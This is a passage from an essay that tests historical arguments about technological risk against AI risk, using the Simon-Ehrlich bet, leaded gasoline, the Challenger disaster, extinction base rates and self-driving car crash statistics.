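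The economist Julian Simon believed in this mechanism so strongly that he offered to bet on it. Ehrlich and his colleagues accepted, and chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. The bet covered $200 worth of each metal at 29 September 1980 prices. If the same quantities cost more ten years later, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would.

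World population grew by more than 800 million in those ten years, but the price of the basket barely moved. It went from $1,000 to $1,003.93, as Cato Unbound's *Resources Are More Abundant Than Ever, and People Are the Reason* (2021) recounts. To keep up with inflation it would have had to reach about $1,580, so Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for the difference, $576.07. The real price had fallen by 36%. (Reason puts the fall at more than half, perhaps by comparing the cheque with the original $1,000.)

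Simon was also lucky. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) found that nickel and chromium were more expensive in 1989 than in 1980, and that each man would have won about half the time if they had made the same bet in every decade since 1900. An earlier study, described in Human Progress' *Luck or Insight*, tested 98 overlapping ten-year periods and found that Ehrlich would have won 61% of them. He would also have won 59% of 25-year periods.

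The result of Simon's bet is weak evidence, because metal prices over ten years depend mostly on booms, recessions and cartels. Simon always admitted that he could lose. Long-run prices are much better evidence for his view. Four of the five metals cost roughly what they did in 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. If these metals were running out, their prices should have risen over a century in which production grew that much.

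Donella Meadows, who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth* (1972), another well-known warning about resources, reported the objection that prices barely reflect physical scarcity until a resource is nearly exhausted. This resembles the turkey objection, and it does include a mechanism. But an owner who expected copper to run out in twenty years could make a fortune by leaving it in the ground, and if many owners did so, the price would rise well before the end. The objection therefore holds only if nearly all owners fail to see the shortage coming.

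### Lists of failed predictions

Ehrlich's forecast is the main example in a broader argument that people have always predicted doom and it has never come. Ridley gave a well-known version in "Apocalypse Not" (*Wired*, August 2012), which reviewed half a century of warnings about chemicals, diseases, population and resources. He acknowledged that some of the warnings had partly come true and that action had averted others.

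Later versions apply the argument to AI, often without those qualifications. The Economic Times' *Why I am an Opt'AI'mist* (2025) argues that past predictions of doom, such as resource scarcity and nuclear winter, did not come true, and cites Simon's bet as an example of human ingenuity. But nuclear winter is a forecast of how smoke from burning cities would affect the climate after a nuclear war. No such war has happened, so that forecast has not failed.

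The list gained an entry on 13 November 2026, the date on which Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had predicted that world population would become infinite (DeGeurin, 2026). Their forecast, published in *Science* in 1960, fitted a curve to population estimates covering two thousand years. On this curve, the population in billions is roughly 179 divided by the number of years left until November 2026. The formula gives about 17 billion people for 2016, when the actual population was about 7.5 billion. The forecast failed because people had smaller families and population growth slowed from the late 1960s. It was an enumerative induction, and its failure shows that two thousand years of data can mislead pessimists as easily as optimists.

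Some items on such lists were never predictions of doom. The venture capitalist Sarah Guo has said that people once thought trains and electricity would end the world, but the fears on record are much smaller. Victorian doctors speculated that the jolting and speed of trains could drive passengers mad, and railway by-laws put "insane persons" in separate carriages. New Yorkers feared overhead electric wires after a crowd watched a lineman, John Feeks, die in 1889. Their fear was justified, and the city made companies bury the wires.

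Ben Landau-Taylor, who is sceptical about AI doom himself, reached a similar conclusion in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, a 2026 essay. He found no popular fear that technology would destroy civilisation during the Industrial Revolution, or when trains and electric light arrived. The fear began after the First World War. He thinks it has followed much the same course ever since:

1. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if taken to an extreme, usually with sound logic.
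2. Some of them paint a vivid picture of it happening within a decade or two, on much weaker grounds.
3. Activists, journalists and novelists drop the caveats.
4. After twenty or thirty years people lose interest, although nobody has refuted the original argument.

He thinks the weak point is the leap from "possible" to "soon". Checking for that leap is a useful test of an AI forecast that gives a date, but it doesn't apply to the claim that a superintelligent system would be dangerous whenever it arrived. He says people should judge each prediction on its technical merits.

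Landau-Taylor's cases do not all support complacency. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin warned that bombers would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Landau-Taylor counts this as a failed prophecy because civilisation survived, but that war killed some 73 million people. He also writes that industry solved the pollution problem, but adds that most wealthy countries had made the necessary improvements compulsory.

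The list is also short. His essay describes about six dangers before AI that the public widely expected to end civilisation: modern war, nuclear weapons, overpopulation, resource depletion, pollution and global warming. Even if all six had turned out to be harmless without anyone acting on them, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next such prediction is correct would still be about 39%. The LessWrong post *Memetic Judo #1* counts only predictions that many relevant experts supported, and concludes that most described real threats that people averted. But its tally has only four cases, which its author listed from memory.

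### What a list can prove

Scott Alexander asked on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, what people think they are proving when they cite one of these failures, and he considered several interpretations. His example was the claim that people once feared coffee, coffee proved safe, and AI will therefore be safe too.

As a counterexample, the failure refutes the claim that alarms are always right, but hardly anyone believes that. Alexander admits that his own side makes the same mistake. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, likes to point out that Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Szilard thought of the chain reaction. This proves that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but it proves very little about superintelligence.

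Failed famine forecasts might be cited as evidence that most alarms come to nothing. To establish that, someone would also have to count the real dangers that people ignored or noticed too late, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and the tensions before 1914. If half of 200 serious warnings had been correct, a writer could still fill a book with the other hundred, and it would look just as impressive as if all 200 had failed. A list of past warnings also cannot include a correct warning of human extinction, because nobody would be left to compile it.

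The example might instead illustrate a human bias towards alarm. Pinker argues that people have this bias, and Ehrlich's popularity is some evidence of it. Alexander replies that people are also biased towards ignoring dangers that are frightening or expensive to fix, and that deciding which bias to correct for is as hard as the original question.

He adds that it matters how the person found the example. Each failed alarm is evidence if the person surveyed past alarms without knowing how they had ended, but if they went looking for failures, one more adds almost no evidence, because everyone already knew that some existed. The famine case is still informative because we know why the famine did not come, and can ask whether anything like plant breeding or the price of copper would protect people from a dangerous AI. Simon's mechanism works because a shortage hurts buyers early and rewards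 whoever relieves it, whereas a company that takes a risk with AI may lose nothing by it until something goes wrong.

### Cowen's agnosticism

The economist Tyler Cowen makes a different argument from history in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023). He writes that nobody at the start of printing had any real idea of the changes it would bring, and that the same was true of fire and fossil fuels. He concludes that the right response to AI is "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as quite unlikely. He also warns that people become more pessimistic the longer they argue about the future in the abstract, because destruction is easier to describe than the many adjustments that hold a society together.

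Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* describes hunger in several countries at length but gives the new wheat and rice only a few sentences. Cowen argues for radical agnosticism about AI, yet he expects its benefits to outweigh its harms considerably. He says that anyone replaying history would choose to have the printing press, despite the wars of religion that followed it. This is inductive optimism, which radical agnosticism rules out just as it rules out forecasts of doom.

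Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would be reassured by not knowing what to expect. Killing everyone might be only one of a hundred things the aliens could want, but that would not make its probability 1%, because the hundred possibilities are not equally likely.

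He also offers two rival base rates. About a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture have not killed humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But by his count, a more intelligent human species has replaced and wiped out an earlier one about a dozen times, which suggests a risk near 100%. The second figure is less certain than he implies, since some of those species probably evolved into their successors, but his point is that choosing either reference class requires an argument.

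Alexander's own rule of assigning a 50% probability under total uncertainty doesn't work well either. Someone equally ignorant about whether AI will kill everyone, make everyone rich or change very little would have to give each outcome 50%, for a total of 150%. Total uncertainty doesn't justify any particular probability, high or low. Alexander's estimate at the time, a 33% chance of extinction, came from his views about how AI works, which others can examine and dispute.

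Cowen's best reply is that keeping things as they are is not an option, because the world is leaving a long period of stability anyway. He also fears that China would lead if America stopped. If waiting is as uncertain as going ahead, uncertainty alone is no reason to wait. But waiting is easier to reverse. A country that delays a technology for five years can still adopt it later, though it loses something by waiting, while nobody can undo an extinction. Cowen supports work on making AI do what people intend, and has funded some of it.

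## Leaded gasoline and the question of which harms to count

The famine Ehrlich predicted is the standard example of a false alarm. Leaded gasoline is an equally good example of a correct alarm that people ignored. It did enormous harm for decades, but that harm did not appear in any of the accident statistics that optimists cite.

In the early 1920s General Motors wanted more powerful engines, but the fuel ignited too early and made them knock. Thomas Midgley, who later led the search for CFCs, found that adding tetraethyl lead to the fuel stopped the knocking. Doctors had known since Roman times that lead damages the brain. In 1924 General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil created the Ethyl Corporation to make the additive. Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that the companies kept the word "lead" out of its name and sales literature so as not to alarm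 the public.

### A safety record of 27 months

In October 1924 a worker at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate and died within days. Four of his colleagues died the same week, and another 35 had severe symptoms of lead poisoning. At a DuPont plant in the same state, so many workers saw imaginary insects that they called it "the house of butterflies". New York State banned leaded gasoline, and the US Surgeon General called a conference for May 1925.

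Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, told the conference that 27 months of public use should have been long enough for some poisonings to become known. None had, so he was prepared to call the fuel safe. Few people knew that the Ethyl Corporation was paying him as a consultant.

Hayhurst relied on a record of zero events, but the rule of three assumes that somebody would notice an event if it happened. This was a bigger problem than the record's short length. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that conditions would "grow worse so gradually" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed the danger. He also thought that 999 out of 1,000 ordinary doctors would fail to recognise a mild case of poisoning from inhaled lead, according to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* (Mielke, 2018). If he was right, doctors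 would still have reported no cases after another fifty years. Laboratories could not have found the cases either, because no instrument could measure small enough quantities of lead until the 1940s.

The two sides also disagreed about the burden of proof. A doctor who had treated some of the workers wanted the fuel off the market until someone had shown conclusively that it was not poisonous. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called it an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in some experiments.

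Hayhurst had privately told the Public Health Service that he agreed with a colleague who wanted the public to stop using lead. But he feared such restrictions would hold back human progress, since the same argument would apply to "the thousand and one other poisons" of modern life. This is a fair objection to demanding proof of safety for everything, but it was weak in the case of lead because engineers had a substitute. In 1921 Midgley had driven to an engineers' meeting in a car running on petrol mixed with 30% alcohol, and praised alcohol for burning cleanly without knocking. Alcohol cost more, and the companies stood to make much less money from it.

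After the conference, a committee studied 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers for seven months. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and urged the government to keep investigating. The government did not, and for the next 40 years the Ethyl Corporation and General Motors ran and paid for all the research on the additive.

Robert Kehoe, the companies' leading scientist, compared workers who handled the additive with men in the same plant who did not. He found lead in both groups and concluded that it occurred naturally in the body and could not be very harmful. Critics pointed out that everyone in the plant had been breathing the fumes. Kehoe then tested farmers in a remote Mexican village, found lead in them and in their food and utensils, and took this as confirmation. Independent scientists did not show until the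 1960s and 1970s that people were carrying hundreds of times more lead than before the Industrial Revolution.

The United States began to remove lead from gasoline in 1975, partly because lead was poisoning children and partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet pollution rules. In 2002, 117 countries still used leaded gasoline, according to the UN Environment Programme's press release *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021). Algeria, the last of them, stopped in July 2021.

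### Deaths that no certificate records

*Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (Angrand, Collins and colleagues, 2022) reviewed studies from around the world and found that blood lead fell wherever governments took lead out of gasoline. In the United States, the average blood lead level fell by more than 90% between 1976 and 1995. Bans on lead in paint and plumbing probably helped, but the decline closely followed the amount of lead in gasoline from year to year.

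UNEP says that ending leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year, and cites studies suggesting that the fuel lowered children's IQ by 5 to 10 points. Researchers can't count these deaths from death certificates, because lead kills adults mainly through heart disease and strokes, which have many other causes. Instead, they estimate how much lead people have in their blood and how much that raises their risk.

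These estimates vary widely, and none of them is settled. They also cover lead from every source, including paint, batteries and cookware as well as old petrol fumes, so petrol can't be blamed for all of the deaths. For 2019, the Global Burden of Disease project, an international effort to count deaths by cause, put the toll at about 0.9 million, as *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports. Larsen and Sánchez-Triana (2023), in *Global health burden and cost of lead exposure in children and adults*, put deaths from heart and circulatory disease alone at 5.5 million for the same year. A later estimate for 2021, in *Global burden of cardiovascular disease attributable to lead exposure*, was 1.48 million, with an uncertainty range from below zero to 3.08 million. The latest figure, in WHO's *Lead poisoning* (2026), is more than 3.5 million for 2023. The revision moved lead from 18th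 to eighth among risk factors for death worldwide, according to Air Quality News' *Lead exposure linked to 3.5 million heart disease deaths globally*.

Lead's effect on children's intelligence shows how a large harm can escape notice. Larsen and Sánchez-Triana calculate that children under five lost 765 million IQ points in 2019. Pure Earth's *Global health burden and cost of lead exposure* reports an average loss of 5.9 points per child in low- and middle-income countries. No parent could detect a loss of five points in one child. But IQ scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100, and about 2.3% of people score below 70. If everyone loses five points, that share rises to 4.8%. About twice as many children then need special help, and their families cannot tell whether lead was the reason.

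American roads became much safer per mile driven during these decades, while exhaust from the cars on them was poisoning children who lived nearby. The accident figures left out this harm because officials were counting crashes, not because anyone had falsified the data.

### Adding up the other harms

If accident statistics can omit a harm as large as that from leaded petrol, they might also omit enough other harms to overturn the claim that technology has made life safer. One way to check is to start with the figure most favourable to the optimists and add the harms they tend to leave out.

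Worldwide life expectancy has risen from about 32 years in 1900 to about 73 now, mostly because far fewer children die. Technology was not the only cause, since governments had to build the sewers and pay for the vaccines. Still, the claim easily holds on this measure.

Starting in 1900 does favour the optimists. The forum post *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* argues that the largest technological changes hurt most of the people who lived through them. It says farming worsened health for some ten thousand years and early industry raised death rates in towns for much of the nineteenth century, while vaccines and sanitation helped people from the start. The evidence for the pattern is thin. Apart from farming and industry, most of the cases came from asking ChatGPT a question that was, by the post's own account, leading, and one reader objected that large cities had been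 deadly since ancient Rome. But an average over several generations can hide a bad half-century, and people who live through a change may reasonably care more about those years than about the average.

The next harms to add are deaths from tobacco, air pollution and industrial war. Cigarettes, which machines have mass-produced since the 1880s, killed about 100 million people in the twentieth century and still cause more than a tenth of all deaths. Estimates of deaths from fossil-fuel air pollution range from about one million to nearly nine million a year. The Second World War killed 73 million people.

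None of this overturns the claim, because life expectancy already includes these deaths, and subtracting them from the gain would count them twice. The pollution figure also leaves out the benefits of the same fuels, which powered hospitals and water pumps. But tobacco is a counterexample to the idea that a popular product will become safe once people know that it kills. Doctors have had strong evidence against cigarettes since the 1950s, yet companies kept selling them and people who were already addicted kept buying them.

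The verdict on past technologies changes if harms to animals count. People now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, about ten times as many as in the early 1960s, and most spend their lives in factory farms. A typical broiler chicken lives for about six weeks in a crowded shed. About 543 vertebrate species have also disappeared since 1900, according to *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation*. If the species now closest to extinction die out by 2050, the total since 1900 will reach 1,058, compared with about nine at the natural extinction rate.

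Technology has still made human life safer, but it is hard to say the same of life in general. Most farmed animals would never have existed without modern farming, so an optimist could correctly answer that it has not made them less safe. But that only helps the optimist's case if the animals' lives are worth living, which is very doubtful for many in factory farms. So many animals are farmed that anyone who thinks their suffering matters even slightly has to weigh it against the gains to people.

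Other harms have yet to occur. Lead from gasoline remains in city soil and in the bones of people who breathed it. During pregnancy, some of the lead in bone returns to the blood and reaches the fetus, so a woman who grew up beside a busy road can pass on the exposure decades later. Mielke found that lead levels in New Orleans soil and in children's blood fell after the flood of 2005. He attributes the drop in soil lead to clean coastal sediment that the storm surge left on top, which most cities have not received.

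Warming is a much larger delayed harm of the same kind. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so people have already enjoyed the benefits of burning coal and oil while much of the damage is still ahead. Pinker takes comfort from a 44% fall in the carbon dioxide emitted per dollar of economic output, though he agrees the problem is nowhere near solved. But warming depends on total emissions, which have kept rising because the economy has grown faster than emissions per dollar have fallen. Few projections show warming erasing the whole gain in life expectancy since 1900. The claim that technology made human life safer probably still holds when warming is counted, but it now depends partly on forecasts.

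### Danger that has not yet done any harm

Nuclear arsenals are the last item to add. States hold roughly 12,000 warheads, about 85% fewer than at the peak, as Pinker points out. No one has died in a nuclear attack since 1945, so these weapons add nothing to a count of deaths.

Weapons arsenals differ from everything else in the tally because their danger is the probability of a future disaster. Lead, tobacco and warming have already caused harm or are causing it now, and better research can narrow the estimates. Statisticians calculate life expectancy from the deaths that occurred in a given year, so the risk of a disaster doesn't affect the figure until the disaster happens.

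A technology can lower yearly deaths while raising the chance of the worst outcome. For example, a country of 100 million people might burn coal for its electricity, with smoke that kills 10,000 people a year. It could then switch to a power source that kills only 1,000 people a year but carries a small chance of an accident that would kill everyone in the country.

| | Coal | New source |
|---|---|---|
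| Deaths in an ordinary year | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance each year that everyone dies | none | 1 in 5,000 |
| Average deaths a year, including that chance | 10,000 | 21,000 |

The country has about a 99% chance of getting through the first 50 years without the accident. By then it will almost certainly have saved 450,000 lives, and its statisticians will rightly report that deaths from power generation have fallen by 90%. The switch was still bad, because on average it kills twice as many people as coal did.

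If the yearly chance of the accident were 1 in 50,000 instead, the average would be only 3,000 deaths and the switch would be a good one. The two options break even at about 1 in 11,000. By the rule of three, the country would need about 33,000 years without an accident for its record alone to show that the risk was below that level, so the people choosing between coal and the new source must study how the accident could happen.

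Nuclear weapons may be a real example. If fear of them has kept the great powers from fighting each other since 1945, they have prevented conventional wars that would have killed millions, while making a much worse war possible.

Pinker doubts that anyone can calibrate the risk of extreme events, so he would distrust the 1 in 5,000 in this example. But his doubt applies equally to a probability of zero, and anyone who leaves the arsenals out of the tally is in effect treating their risk as zero.

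### Natural and human-made extinction

Extinction is the one case where researchers can compare a natural risk with a human-made one, because people have faced the natural risk for so long. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) apply the same reasoning as for the years without nuclear war to the survival of *Homo sapiens*, which has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 the chance would be 10%, so a higher rate is unlikely. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago lowers this second bound to 1 in 870,000.

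One objection is that only a species that survived could do this calculation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer that if extinction were common, the few species that lived long enough to develop science would mostly have done so early and would look back on a short history, whereas human history is long. In their simplest model, correcting for this survivorship bias loosens the bounds by less than a factor of two. The bias becomes severe only if science could hardly have arisen any sooner than it did, which they find implausible. Their bounds also fit other evidence, such as the rate at which asteroids at least five kilometres wide strike the earth, about once every six million years.

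The bound covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history. Nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and other new dangers have no long record, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that judging them "relies far more on speculation". They use the Cuban missile crisis as an illustration. President Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their most cautious bound on the natural risk. Both Kennedy's odds and the one-in-a-thousand figure are guesses, and the second could easily be far too high. *Extinction of the human species* points out that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments in which people live.

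In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, a philosopher and one of the three researchers behind the bound, put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 10,000 from natural causes and about 1 in 6 from human causes. He defines an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse from which humanity could never recover. The natural figure is based on two million years of survival, while the human-made figure is Ord's own judgment. He warns that his estimates for particular dangers could easily be three times too high or too low.

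More than half of Ord's 1 in 6 comes from AI, to which he gives 1 in 10, so quoting the total to someone who thinks AI will be safe assumes what is in dispute. The contrast holds without AI, since Ord puts the risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000, ten times his figure for all natural causes together.

### Pinker's reply about asteroids

Pinker argues that technology has made this era "a uniquely safe one", because earlier people could do nothing about asteroids or supervolcanoes. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, he writes, and hunter-gatherers would have been living in "a geological shooting gallery" even if nobody had invented anything. Astronomers can now track asteroids, and engineers could push a dangerous one off course. He adds that NASA has worked out how to cool a supervolcano by pumping water into it and drawing off the heat.

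He is right that technology removes some natural dangers. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit. Nobody has tried to cool a supervolcano, but his point does not depend on every scheme working.

By Ord's estimate, a technology that abolished every natural threat would remove a risk of only about 1 in 10,000 per century. This era can be uniquely safe from extinction only if the dangers people have created add less risk than that. Pinker doesn't estimate that added risk, and his distrust of stated probabilities makes it hard for him to do so. New dangers can also make old ones worse. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention that a government might mistake a minor asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate.

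Pinker's argument is stronger over very long periods, because a species without technology will eventually be wiped out by an asteroid or eruption. But the argument still requires the human-made risk to fall. At a constant natural risk of 1 in 10,000 per century, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting another million years. If technology replaced that risk with a constant human-made risk of 1 in 1,000 per century, the chance would be about 1 in 20,000.

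## The Space Shuttle and self-driving cars as tests of a safety record

Nobody can yet check Ord's estimates against events. Engineers also estimate risks before the first disaster, but they sometimes learn afterwards how accurate their estimates were. In the early 1980s, NASA managers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. On 28 January 1986, after 24 successful flights, the Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Companies that run self-driving cars also cite good safety records, and the best of these deserves much more trust than the Shuttle's did.

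### What 24 safe flights could show

By the rule of three, the Shuttle's 24 flights without a loss put the 95% upper bound on the risk of a loss at about 12% per flight. The record was therefore compatible with a fatal accident in one flight out of nine on average.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the risk of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight. Managers put it at 1 in 100,000, and Feynman pointed out that at that rate NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

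The 24 successful flights did little to settle this disagreement. Such a run was almost certain if the managers were right and 79% likely if the engineers were. Someone who first thought the two estimates equally likely should have given the managers' estimate only a 56% chance after those flights. The failure of the next flight moved the odds to nearly 800 to 1 in favour of the engineers.

The range safety officer had studied a larger record, nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used in the Shuttle's two boosters. He counted 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature rockets, and that great care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew. Because the Shuttle did, they wrote, its probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that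 it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

The two sides disagreed about the reference class. People probably do take more care over a rocket with a crew, but the officials had no evidence that care makes rockets a thousand times safer. Even the engineers' reference class may have made the Shuttle look safer than it was. In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely found that new launch vehicles fail far more often in their early flights than risk models predict, because the models describe a mature vehicle whose early faults engineers have already found.

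### Scorched O-rings

Each booster was built in segments. In each joint between segments, a pair of rubber O-rings, with putty in front of them, kept the burning gas inside. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings. On the second flight, in November 1981, gas burned away part of one ring.

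Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of an O-ring, and found in laboratory tests that a ring missing 0.095 inches still sealed. NASA kept flying on that margin of about 5%. In April 1985, gas removed 0.171 inches from a ring in a booster's nozzle joint. That ring had failed to seal, and only the backup ring, which was also damaged, held the gas in. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, responded by placing a formal constraint on further launches, but then waived it for every later flight, including *Challenger*'s.

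The damage was becoming more common as the number of successful flights grew. To check that the rings sealed, technicians pumped air into the joints, and NASA raised the pressure of this test twice. The air blew holes in the putty, which let jets of hot gas reach the rings. The share of flights with damage in a nozzle joint rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Engineers knew the test was partly to blame, but they wanted to be sure the rings sealed.

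Shuttle officials claimed a safety factor of three because gas had eroded an O-ring to only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in an experiment. Feynman compared the ring to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under the load the bridge was meant to carry. He wrote that such a bridge has no safety factor at all, even though it is still standing.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance". It works roughly as follows:

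1. Engineers see something that their design should have ruled out.
2. They investigate, and find a reason to think that it is tolerable.
3. The next flight succeeds, and what they tolerated becomes the new standard.
4. They judge the next, slightly worse problem against the new standard instead of the original one.

Many people blamed the Challenger accident on managers who had knowingly gambled with lives to keep to a schedule. Vaughan argued that they had mostly followed NASA's procedures, and that each decision looked reasonable to the people making it. Her account fits the long series of formal reviews in which NASA accepted the O-ring damage, but it fits some of Thiokol's engineers less well. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo that a failed joint would be "a catastrophe of the highest order", and in October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report with the word "HELP!"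 Neither man had come to see the damage as normal, but they lacked the power to stop the flights.

Feynman found that NASA had also relaxed its standards for the Shuttle's main engines, whose turbine blades cracked. The Federal Aviation Administration counted a crack as a failure, but NASA came to count only a complete break, and by that definition no engine had failed. A record of no failures is weak evidence of safety if the people who keep it can change what counts as a failure.

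The night before the launch was unusually cold, and rubber stiffens in the cold. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight, but their managers overruled them. In the discussion, managers looked only at the flights with O-ring damage and saw no pattern in the temperatures. Among all flights, the four at 63°F or below all had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the damaged ones was under half a percent. *Challenger*'s joints were at 31°F (about −1°C) when it lifted off, and one of them failed.

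Feynman did find that one part of the Shuttle, its flight software, deserved its good record. A separate team tested the software as a hostile customer would, and treated any error as very serious. But managers had recently suggested cutting the tests that produced this record, because they took the record to mean that testing was unnecessary so late in the Shuttle's history.

### The risk NASA calculated later

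NASA's Space Shuttles flew 135 times, and two were lost. The second, *Columbia*, broke up on its return to Earth in 2003 because foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing at launch. Foam had fallen off on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, and there had been 87 safe flights in a row since the first accident. If the chance of losing a Shuttle had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, as NASA managers had estimated, the chance of losing two or more in 135 flights would have been about one in a million. At 1 in 100 per flight, the expected number of losses would have been 1.35.

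Even the engineers were probably too optimistic about the early flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used 30 years of flight experience to recalculate the risk at different stages of the programme. A press report on NASA's study, reproduced on collectSPACE, gives the risk as 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, ending with the loss of *Challenger*. The crude bound of 12% was closer to these figures than any estimate made at the time. If the figures are right, the chance of completing the first 24 flights safely was only about 7%, so either the early crews were very lucky or the calculation, made with hindsight, is somewhat too high.

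The successful flights also did little to make the Shuttle safer. Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because NASA did not address its main causes. It fell in steps after accidents made those causes obvious, and by the end of the program it was almost ten times lower. It could also rise, for example when NASA gave up some safety margin for better performance. Anyone who expects AI to become safer just because people use it more has to explain why it would not follow this pattern.

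### How many miles would be enough

Self-driving cars raise the same statistical problem, but a fleet of them makes far more trips than the Shuttle did. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives the answer:

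3 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

If self-driving cars drive about 275 million miles without a death, one can be 95% confident that their death rate is no higher than the human one. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the human rate is 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, the top of the range that *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives for the years since 2014, the required distance falls to about 214 million miles.

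A car exactly as safe as a human driver would pass this test, driving 275 million miles without a death, only 5% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing, a car would need to be about 13 times safer than a human driver. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of showing only that it is no worse than the human rate, would take about 96 deaths and, at the human rate, 8.8 billion miles.

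Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly RAND's distance. But RAND's test allows no deaths, and one person died in January 2025 when a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. The Waymo was not to blame, but the death still counts because human death rates also include crashes that were somebody else's fault. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

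### What the crash comparisons found

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates takes fewer miles of driving. The main independent comparison is *Rise of the machines*, by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of American car insurers. It has not yet been peer reviewed.

The researchers first had to account for differences in how crashes are reported. Companies running driverless cars had to report almost any contact, while human drivers fail to report about a third of crashes that injure someone. The researchers therefore read the reports of 736 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%.

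By this standard, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. That was 68% fewer than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of road in the same places, though allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%. Other vehicles also hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven ones, which is evidence against the suspicion that driverless cars avoid blame by braking so abruptly that others run into them.

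Waymo's own researchers have published peer-reviewed comparisons of its cars with human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the one at 7.1 million miles, which found 80% fewer crashes with injuries. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and found that collisions between vehicles at intersections fell the most. On its safety website, Waymo reports that its cars had three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone in 271.3 million miles, and that human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

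| Driverless miles | Comparison made by | Result against human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | Waymo researchers, peer-reviewed | 80% fewer injury crashes |
| 25.3 million | Swiss Re, an insurer, with Waymo | 92% fewer injury claims |
| about 50 million | IIHS, preprint | 81% fewer injury crashes |
| 271.3 million | Waymo, on its website | 82% fewer injury crashes |

Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human-driven car is old and the average driver is often distracted, so the comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. The insurance study answers much of this objection. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), the study found that Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than even the newest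 human-driven cars, which have such features.

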